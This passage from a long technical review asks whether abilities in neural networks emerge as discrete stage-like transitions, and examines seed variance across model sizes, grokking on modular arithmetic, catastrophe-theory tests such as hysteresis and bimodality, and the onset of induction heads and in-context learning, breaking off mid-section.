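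Suppose a training run's chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A laboratory that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of four places. It has a 41% chance of seeing performance drop at least once as size increases. Over many runs, the average success rate rises by 20 points per size, but the most common outcome switches from failure to success in the middle. The addition models behaved much like this, with a leap in the most common score and a smoother rise in the mean.

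The mean combines two quantities that can change separately:

mean score = q · s + (1 − q) · f

where q is the share of successful runs, s is their average score and f is the average score of the rest. For addition, the researchers counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. Both q and s rose gradually, except between two and three layers. On the counting task, widening the models first lowered the mean and then raised it, but the successful runs improved throughout. The mean had fallen because fewer runs succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves in larger language models might have the same explanation.

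Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suggest a reason why the chance of success would rise with size. If each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, a model with more heads is more likely to have one that finds it. With H heads that each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

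1 − 0.95^H

which is 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. Real heads aren't independent, and some skills need several heads to learn complementary patterns. But the formula shows how a smooth change in probability can coexist with an abrupt change in each run.

Exact match could have created the two clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* artificially, so the researchers also used a continuous score. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged over problems:

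error = average over problems of (highest loss on any token)

This measure captures the rare mistake that spoils a long answer, without using an arbitrary pass mark. The addition models still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the unsuccessful cluster was more spread out, and at one size where about a quarter of the runs failed, it was only a wide bump in the tail of the distribution.

At the smallest sizes, no addition model could handle the longer problems. Once models had three layers or two heads per layer, the successful cluster appeared suddenly, already well separated from the other. The researchers call this the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only at a larger size, so someone who trained one model per size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be to succeed.

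The minimum capacity is this study's best evidence for a threshold in size. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so nobody can look for a gradual change between two layers and three. And even if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The counting task gives stronger evidence for a minimum size, because one-layer models failed to generalize at every width even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

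### Restarting Qwen on MMLU

To avoid the cost of training larger models from scratch, the researchers took two trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times per mixture with the smaller model, though an appendix gives only 20 for the larger one.

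When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%.

The two clusters at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss. The dip test gave a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a single-humped distribution would produce a dip this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Loss also revealed clusters among weak models with similar accuracy scores. The models' ordinary training loss formed one smooth hump, so the split wasn't just due to some restarts going badly overall.

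This rules out a pass mark as the cause, but we can learn little about the models' knowledge from the result. A model that always answered A would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a model scoring near zero wasn't answering with a valid letter. The jump between clusters came mostly from learning the answer format, though some models in the upper cluster did recover part of the knowledge the original Qwen models had.

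The restarts also weren't independent training runs, because they shared all the earlier layers, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens. Models trained from scratch might vary more because they would have less in common, or they might vary less because a full training run gives models that start slowly more time to catch up. The experiment shows that a random restart can determine whether a model learns an answer format from limited practice, but not that large models trained from scratch would split into two groups on MMLU.

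### Two rules for forming a question

The same researchers' grammar experiment is smaller but easier to interpret. They trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setup. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and every question in training fit both rules.

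The test used sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other.

With one mixture of training sentences, the three-layer models' scores formed a single group around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so greater size made the models more consistent but not always correct. The researchers still found two groups when using a continuous loss, and the dip test supported this result.

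This is better evidence of a change in kind than a histogram of addition scores. A run at 0% consistently applies a wrong rule, like a child who predicts that the scale will balance whenever the weights are equal, so it has not simply learned less. The researchers also knew before the test what each rule would produce. A wide spread of general skill could create humps at 0% and 100%, but it wouldn't explain why the failing models made the particular mistakes that the first-verb rule produces. However, the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar, and the researchers deliberately used training data that fit both rules.

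### Fifty Pythia runs

Ordinary training looks much more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. Each run has 154 public checkpoints.

On the benchmarks where the models learned anything, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 across seeds and sizes, and final scores were similar within each size. The researchers found only two outliers, both runs of models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. These runs look more like training accidents than members of a second group.

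The rule for finding outliers was poorly suited to finding groups, though. It flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. If k of ten runs fail equally badly and the others do equally well, each failure lies

√((10 − k)/k)

standard deviations below the mean. This is 3 for one failure, 1.5 for three and 1 for five, so the rule would miss an even split entirely. Such a split would still have been obvious in their plots as a wide spread between seeds, and they saw no sign of one. But on four of the harder benchmarks no model did better than chance, so the study can't show how those abilities would have arrived.

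Runs with similar scores also disagreed on many answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. They suspect that the early agreement came from all the models giving the same wrong answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities that five of the runs at each size gave to the next token. The runs became much more alike between about steps 16 and 256, when they were mostly learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though the loss fell throughout. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest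 ended about as different from one another as they had started. The runs agreed least on rare words. These results show that runs can reach a similar loss in different ways, but they are averages of gradual differences, so they don't show whether the runs form groups.

Seeds can matter for bigger models too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the training data was the same. Scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, were relatively stable. Large differences between runs don't necessarily mean that the runs fall into two groups.

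Baherwani and colleagues looked at the Pythia runs one question at a time and found much more abrupt changes. In one test, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, which it had to supply. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but at different times, and some smaller runs never did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints.

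The two studies are compatible because questions of the same kind can switch at different times within a single run. An average over hundreds of questions hides these switches, just as an average over many children hides the switches in each child, and it can start rising at the same step for every seed. Baherwani and colleagues' evidence comes from only a few chosen questions, so it doesn't show how common the switches are. Their checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so an apparent switch could be a fairly quick but continuous change.

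Runs might also fall into two groups at the end of training for a simpler reason. If each run switches suddenly but at a random time, some will have switched by step 143,000, when training stops, and others will not. The unsuccessful runs might then succeed with more training.

### Telling two groups from one wide one

Finding two humps is therefore only a start, and even Schapiro and McClelland's gradual network produced them.

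A better sign of two groups is a gap between them that contains no scores, because rescaling can't fill it. Showing that the gap is empty takes many runs. If none of ten runs has an intermediate score, as many as 26% of all possible runs could still have one, at the 95% confidence level. With 80 runs the upper limit is about 4%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. Ten Pythia seeds per size are enough to reveal a dramatic split but not to show that the gap is empty.

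Researchers should also test whether two groups fit the data better than a single wide distribution of log-odds, an alternative the balance-scale analysis did not consider. The test needs enough questions to measure log-odds when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, where a short test gives many runs identical scores. If the single distribution fits just as well, two humps in the distribution of accuracy are not evidence of two groups.

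Evidence from inside the models doesn't depend on how anyone scales the scores. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a switch into the checkpoint just before it, and patterns from 16 heads restored most of the missing performance. The switch therefore corresponds to an internal difference that researchers can identify separately, which is what Brainerd wanted from a stage. Even within one run, the important heads could differ between questions of the same type. The sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, about five times as much as random sets would.

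Researchers can also follow each run through time. Visser and Speekenbrink do this with a hidden Markov model, a mixture model in which a learner's current group affects the next one. They applied it to one person in a word-recognition experiment like the one van der Maas describes, whose fast guesses were 53% accurate and whose slower answers were 90% accurate. Allowing each state to persist lowered the BIC from 904 to 553. If a training run has two real states, it should spend long periods in each and little time in between, whereas a run from one wide group could stay at an intermediate level indefinitely. Anyone could try this on the public Pythia checkpoints without training a new model.

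## Grokking under the tests for a transition

Grokking is a good case for trying the psychologists' tests on a neural network because the networks are small enough to train hundreds of times, and researchers have determined in detail what some of them learn. Grokking also seems to involve a qualitative change, from memorizing answers to computing them. It is much less clear that the network switches between two stable states, as the tests from catastrophe theory require.

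### A jump on a logarithmic axis

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the original finding. In its best-known experiment, a transformer with about 400,000 weights learned division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one hour past 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input format indicated that 49 comes after 48. Its task was to fill in the missing half of the division table.

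The network got nearly all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of success on the unseen problems until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on them.

The famous plot of this result has a logarithmic time axis that starts at step 1. The climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 fills only the last sixth of that axis, so it looks like a sudden leap after a long wait. On a linear axis, the wait would fill the first tenth of the plot and the climb the other nine tenths. The suddenness therefore depends much more on the axis than the delay does. The delay is real on either axis, since the network took at least a hundred times as many steps to begin generalizing as it took to fit its training data.

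The loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell, because the network became more confident in its wrong answers before it improved. This reversal doesn't depend on how anyone scales the score.

The delay also depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues studied a related task, combining ways of rearranging five objects. When the network had 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the time five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together, so there was no grokking.

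### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It turned each number into a set of angles, added the angles, and compared the result with each possible answer. For the sum of a and b, the score of a candidate answer c was roughly

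score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

up to a weight on each term. If c is correct, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. A single value of k would not separate the right answer from the wrong ones very well. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 when k = 14, but it scores −0.99 when k = 35, and its total over all five is only about 1.4.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies (the values of k) greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components were apparently noise.

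Because they knew the algorithm, they could measure it before it affected the score. They calculated one loss using only the five frequencies, which measures how well the rotation method works by itself. They calculated another on the training data with the five frequencies removed, which measures how well the network could do without that method.

| Epochs | Using only the five frequencies | Training data without them | Ordinary loss on unseen sums |
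|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorized its training sums. In the second, it gradually came to rely on rotation, although its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. In the third, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, the memorized answers faded and performance on unseen sums improved sharply.

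This nearly meets Brainerd's standard for an explanation by stages, because the researchers measured the cause separately from the behavior. The two methods also have different structures, so switching from one to the other is a change of kind, even though the new method developed gradually over thousands of epochs.

However, Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by examining the finished network, so the measurements explain a jump that has already happened. They say they could not predict when it would occur.

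Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They looked at how evenly a network's internal activity varied across d directions. If p_k is direction k's share of the total variation, the measure is

H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d

H is 1 when the variation is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies in one direction. In all ten runs, H fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. Ten runs are few enough that this result is consistent with the drop coming first in as few as 69% of runs. Forecasts based on the earlier decline in H came an average of 12,370 steps before generalization, with a 95% range of 6,000 steps either way.

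They also interfered with the decline in H by mixing the network's internal representations of different examples. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, or 8,300 when they also kept the overall size of the weights on its normal course. So the decline is probably part of the cause, although the mixing could easily disrupt other things. But the decline isn't enough on its own, because H also fell in simpler networks that never grokked. The threshold also differed between tasks (it was 0.655 for rearrangements of five objects), so a forecaster would need to have seen the task before.

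### How a gradual change produces a sharp score

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, provide a toy model that shows how this can happen. A circuit is the internal machinery with which a network carries out a method. Their toy network has two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. On training problems both support the right answer. On an unseen problem the generalizing circuit supports the right answer with strength g, while the memorizing circuit supports a particular wrong answer with strength m. With 113 possible answers, the probability of the right one is

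e^g / (111 + e^g + e^m)

Suppose that training slowly shifts strength from m to g while their sum stays at 10:

| g | m | Probability right, training | Probability right, unseen | Loss, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.5% | 0.005% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.5% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.5% | 71% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 99.5% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.005 |

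The same amount of strength moves in each row, but the middle step raises the probability on unseen problems by 61 points and the first raises it by only 0.2. Accuracy changes even more abruptly, because the answer flips as soon as g exceeds m. But the loss on unseen problems falls considerably from the first step. Nothing changes on the training problems. This is Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics, with a competing wrong answer in place of a strict pass mark.

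The scoring can't explain everything in the real network, though. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss on unseen sums also dropped suddenly, and that the total of the squared weights fell much faster during cleanup than before it. The network apparently discarded the old method rather quickly, even though the new one had developed gradually.

### Why the network drops its memorized answers, and how to bring them back

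A network that already gets every training problem right might seem to have no reason to change. Varma and colleagues' answer involves weight decay, a common training technique that adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Memorizing requires larger weights with each added example, while a general rule requires the same weights however many examples it covers. With enough examples, the rule needs smaller weights than memorizing does, and training gradually replaces the memorized answers with the rule. The rule takes longer to learn, so the network memorizes first.

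They separately checked how large the weights had to be for each method. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but networks that had learned the rotation method did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. At some critical number of examples, the two circuits should be equally efficient, and below it memorizing should be more efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked addition and kept training them on a small part of the same data. The networks still got their training problems right, but if the dataset was small enough, their accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The researchers call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the dataset size at which it happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay.

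These successful predictions are good evidence for competition between circuits, but they don't establish hysteresis, because a network could switch at the same point in both directions.

A comparison in an appendix suggests that the two switching points differ. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on unseen sums with roughly 2,000 training examples, while networks that had already grokked ended up at about 70% with only 800–1,000. On small datasets, the networks that had once grokked also finished with a lower training loss, which suggests that the networks that started from random weights were stuck with an inferior solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, but a psychologist could also read the difference as tentative evidence of hysteresis.

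The comparison has two weaknesses as a hysteresis test. First, the 70% run from random weights was unusual, and the researchers suspect that many such runs would have improved with more training. If so, the gap between the two directions may partly reflect stopping training too early. Second, the standard procedure is to raise and lower the amount of data slowly in the same network, and nobody did this.

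Other results from the same experiments count against a cusp. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of epochs before improving. One spent 10 million epochs at about 55%. A network near a cusp shouldn't be able to stay between the two states. Final accuracy also declined smoothly as the researchers removed data, at least when they grouped networks by the size of their weights.

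Weight decay can't be the whole explanation either, since Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in their division experiment. Varma and colleagues speculate that training also pushes toward efficient circuits without weight decay, but more weakly.

### A trap in a network of 170 weights

A more deliberate test comes from Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a three-layer network that only multiplies and adds, which makes it simple enough to analyze exactly. Its task was to learn two features, meaning two relationships between its inputs and outputs, one slightly stronger than the other. For each feature, the network minimizes

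½(λ − η)² + (3β/2) · λ^(2/3)

where η is the feature's true strength, λ is how strongly the network has learned it, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first term rewards learning the feature. The second rises extremely steeply from zero, so a network that ignores the feature makes its total loss worse by learning a little of it, even if learning a lot would help. Ignoring the feature is therefore always a stable state. If β is low enough, learning most of it is a second stable state with a barrier between the two.

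Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network at β = 0.32 from three starting points. From random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. For the second start, they first trained it under a slightly higher penalty, which let it keep only the stronger feature, and then lowered the penalty to 0.32. It remained stuck for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the other feature. For the third, they first used a penalty so high that the network learned neither feature. It then took more than 10,000 epochs at 0.32 to learn both.

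So the network's behavior under identical conditions depended on its history, which is the defining feature of hysteresis. However, the paper shows a slow sweep of the penalty in only one direction, so it does not directly measure two different switching points.

They also tested whether random noise pushed the network over the barrier. Training on small random batches of data jostles the weights, more strongly when the learning rate (the size of each training step) is high. The physics of barrier crossing predicts an escape time τ of

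ln τ = constant + E × (batch size / learning rate)

where E depends on the height of the barrier. They tried five learning rates with 50 seeds each, and the points fell close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.991. That is less decisive than it looks. If there were no barrier and the escape time were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same straight-line fit at those five rates would still have an R² of about 0.91.

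The experiment also doesn't fully match the theory. By the formula above, the two states are equally good when β = (η/2)^(4/3), which is about 0.29 for the weaker feature. At β = 0.32 the trapped state should have been the better one, yet the network left it. The transitions in the simulation happened at slightly higher penalties than the formula gives, which explains only part of the mismatch.

This network is very different from a language model. It has 170 weights instead of billions and can represent only linear relationships. It can't memorize its training examples, so it never goes through the stage that makes grokking puzzling. Most importantly, it got stuck only because the researchers put it in the trap. Language models start from random weights, and this network learned almost immediately when it started that way. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that a network with many features to learn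 might become trapped on its own, by learning some of them and stalling on the rest. That is plausible, but someone would have to show it happening in ordinary training.

### Making the problem larger

Physicists also distinguish a true transition from a merely steep change by studying systems of increasing size. Even a true transition looks rounded in a small system, so they check whether it sharpens in a particular way as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to addition on a clock, using the number of hours as the size. They kept the network the same and tried 13 prime sizes from 53 to 251, with ten different fractions of the table as training data and 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs.

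Like Truong and colleagues, they measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was. Their score m is the logarithm of the variation in the top five directions divided by the variation in all the others. For each combination of size and fraction, they then calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. To see what this does, suppose that a share q of the runs have the same high score and the rest score zero. Then U = 1 − 1/(3q), which is 0.67 if all the runs are high, 0.33 if half are, and negative if fewer than a third are. U therefore describes how the runs are distributed and not just their average.

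In the crossing test, researchers plot U against the training fraction, with one curve per clock size. At a true transition, U should be nearly the same for every size, while on either side it changes as the system grows, so the curves should all cross at about the same point. A gradual change should produce no shared crossing. The curves crossed near a fraction of 0.39, and the crossing did not drift significantly as the clock grew. Bi and colleagues counted only the main cluster of crossings and left out stray ones, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was. In a second experiment, with six clocks of 149 to 397 hours and 11 closely spaced fractions, the crossings were closer together but centered on 0.418.

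Their other test looked at how much m varied between seeds. This variation peaks near the boundary. At a true transition the peak should keep growing as a power of the size, whereas in a smooth change it should eventually level off. They compared a power law with one smooth alternative, a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), where p is the number of hours and b is a constant. They used the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to the BIC:

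AIC = n ln(SS/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of data points, SS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable constants. Both curves have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors. The power law did better, with an AIC lower by 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. If each clock size contributes one peak, a difference of 16.8 means the smooth curve's sum of squared errors was about 16 times the power law's.

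That is strong evidence against this curve, but it rests on only six points, and the largest clock in either experiment has only 7.5 times as many hours as the smallest. A peak that levels off at 1,000 hours would look much the same over this range. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they ruled out one simple alternative, not every smooth change.

Bi and colleagues also checked for bimodality, which van der Maas and Molenaar considered necessary for a cusp transition. Near the boundary, the scores of the 50 seeds formed a single peak. This doesn't rule out every kind of transition, because some physical transitions are continuous and never involve two competing states. But on the largest clocks U became negative, which often indicates two states, so they leave the type of transition open. One of their two checks for separate groups required a balanced number of runs on each side of a gap.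 In the example above, U is negative only when fewer than a third of the runs are in the high group, so that check could have missed the split that a negative U suggests.

Another concern is that the boundary may partly reflect the limit of 40,000 steps per run. Networks with less data take far longer to generalize, so some of the runs below the boundary might have generalized with more time. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with 30% of the table, and one of Varma and colleagues' did so with 12% after about 18 million epochs. Those networks had a different design, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that 39% or 42% is the least data from which a network can learn to add.

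Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, instead varied the network's size, testing eight sizes from 81 to 2,001 weights. A measure of how far disturbances spread through the training updates rose continuously from 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it. But the network trained on all four of the task's possible inputs, so it had no unseen inputs to generalize to.

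### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that grokking is similar to what happens when molten glass cools quickly. The glass gets stuck in a disordered arrangement and then settles very slowly, without crossing from one well-defined state to another. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Zhang's group was responding to an earlier theory that a network must get past an entropy barrier, meaning that very few settings of its weights lie between memorizing and generalizing. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier.

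Bi and colleagues think that a shared crossing and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown. That seems right if their networks had finished changing. They averaged m over the last part of each run to capture its settled value, but a glass can also look settled when observed too briefly. Repeating a few of the runs below the boundary with 100 times as many steps would help decide between the two explanations.

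Some examples of grokking don't seem to need a barrier. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the usual arithmetic tasks. In their account, a network can fit its training data with weights of almost any overall size above some minimum, but it generalizes only if that size falls within a middle range. If the weights start too large, the network fits the training data quickly, and the weights then drift slowly toward that range.

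Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line. With the usual squared error, the loss has only one valley, so the delay can't come from being trapped in the wrong one. They also induced grokking on arithmetic-like tasks by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. Delayed generalization alone is therefore not a sign of two stable states, and different cases of grokking may well have different causes.

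### Grokking in language-model pretraining

The networks in the arithmetic experiments are trained on the same few thousand examples over and over. During pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, the model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so there is usually no long period in which it has memorized everything and learned nothing general.

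*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with public checkpoints. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and compared the loss on 10,000 samples of training text with performance on 10,000 test questions, in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, common sense and specialized knowledge. They focused on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and kept answering correctly, and looked at when that began. Truong and colleagues summarize the result as "asynchronous grokking-like dynamics". Presumably this means the model memorizes and generalizes different material at different times, which would fit the view that a smooth overall curve hides many small jumps.

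Ten checkpoints are too few to tell whether any of these changes was a jump or a gradual rise over a tenth of the training run. Choosing questions that the model ends up answering correctly also guarantees some apparent switches by chance. If three correct answers in a row counted as lasting success, a model that guessed at random on 10,000 four-option questions would seem to have mastered about 156 of them by the last checkpoint. A model that learns something general well after it fits a piece of text may also have learned it from other text in the meantime, which isn't possible in the arithmetic experiments because they have no other text.

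### The flags found so far

The table applies the eight catastrophe flags to the evidence on grokking.

| Flag | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Present in small transformers, though less sudden on an ordinary time axis |
| Bimodality | Not found by Bi and colleagues across 50 seeds |
| Inaccessibility | Contradicted by Varma and colleagues' runs that rested at intermediate accuracy |
| Hysteresis | Dependence on history in the 170-weight network; suggestive in a one-layer transformer |
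| Divergence | No test |
| Anomalous variance | Differences between seeds peak near the boundary |
| Divergence of linear response | No test |
| Critical slowing down | Learning takes much longer with less data, but no test of recovery from a disturbance |

No single network has shown hysteresis, bimodality and inaccessibility together, as children did on the balance scale task. The clearest dependence on history is in a linear network that can't memorize, and the best evidence on fluctuations comes from transformers whose scores formed a single group.

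The arithmetic transformer is the obvious place to look for all three. Researchers would have to gradually remove training examples from a network that has grokked, then gradually put them back, waiting at each step for the network to settle. Settling could take millions of epochs per step near the boundary, but the network is tiny. None of these studies tested a language model for hysteresis.

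## The onset of in-context learning: one change or several

Experiments on grokking usually follow one narrow task, so they provide little evidence about whether several abilities arrive together. The onset of in-context learning is a better case because it affects predictions on almost any long text and researchers understand much of the mechanism behind it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes it as a standard reference point for claims that abilities emerge during training.

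Measures that change at the same time are evidence of a stage only if they could have changed separately. If a doctor records a child's weight in both kilograms and pounds, for example, both records will show any growth spurt in the same week.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and has to predict the next one. An induction head predicts C, in three steps:

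1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token before it. The position of C now carries the information that B came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the current token, the second B, and searches for an earlier position that came just after a B. It finds C.
3. The head copies what it found, which raises the probability of C.

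The letters can stand for any tokens, so the same head can continue a random string that never appeared in training. The second step uses the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

### Four measures in one window

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much easier a token is to predict late in a text than early on:

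in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, as a geometric average. In models with at least two layers, the score's magnitude grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then hardly changed. For the large models, this window came 1–2% of the way through training.

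In the same window, induction heads also formed, the overall loss curve had a bump where it briefly fell faster, and the pattern of losses on 10,000 individual tokens changed direction. None of this happened in a one-layer model.

These four measures amount to only two separate ones. The in-context score, the bump and the pattern of losses all come from the model's losses on ordinary text. The models read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and over 99% of those come after the 50th, so a large improvement late in the text is almost certain to show up in the average loss. The induction-head score comes instead from where each head attends in repeated strings of random tokens, so its agreement with the in-context score is the real evidence that the changes happened together.

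The evidence is also much better for the small models. The researchers saved these every 50 steps, which gave them about 50 checkpoints in a window of that length. They saved the large models only each time the number of steps doubled, so four of the six have only one checkpoint inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. Two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. The researchers also trained each model only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, so something in the text could have set off the change in all of them at once.

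The last possibility now seems unlikely. Olsson and colleagues saw the same change in small models trained on a different collection of text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over training, although the heads' scores rose sharply. Useful examples from before or after the rise worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the period of the rise. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the training examples in that period.

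Changes in individual predictions also point to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' model got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times in the opening of a Harry Potter book. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever came next last time would explain that mistake, but a general improvement in skill wouldn't. No rescaling of the loss would remove its rise on this token, either.

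The constant score after the window is harder to interpret. If a model's loss falls from 3.4 to 2.4 at token 50 and from 3.0 to 2.0 at token 500, its score stays the same, although it now predicts both tokens better. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same improvement between the two tokens is probably harder to achieve when the loss at token 50 is lower, so other mechanisms may have taken over some of the in-context learning.

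### Moving the onset

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear at the same time because both depend on a third change. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have been learning to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other things. To test the role of induction heads more directly, they changed the architecture to make them easier to form.

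An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a key, a list of numbers that describes each token. In the "smeared key" models, each key could include some of the previous token's key:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. A head could now search directly for a token that came after B, without needing an earlier layer to supply that information. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. As predicted, the one-layer model acquired in-context learning, and the two-layer model did so sooner than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

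This is stronger evidence than timing alone because the researchers changed the proposed cause and kept the training the same. If in-context learning began once the model had processed a certain amount of text, its onset should not have shifted. Combining layers can't be essential either, since a one-layer model has only one. But the result is limited to models with one or two layers, and other mechanisms might also benefit from easy access to the previous token.

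Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on the full-scale models.

Psychologists would also want to know whether several abilities appeared at the same time as the shared mechanism. In the 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random strings and also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another helps sort phrases such as "June grape" and "blue pear" into four categories, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. But the researchers examined these heads in the finished model and don't report when it learned to translate or sort. If those abilities came much later than copying, they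 would be a case of Piaget's *décalage*, in which one mechanism spreads slowly from task to task.

### Three parts that need one another

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) later investigated why the change was sudden. They trained a two-layer transformer on pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labeled pictures, then a third picture of one of those two characters, which the model had to label. The researchers shuffled the labels from prompt to prompt so the model couldn't memorize them.

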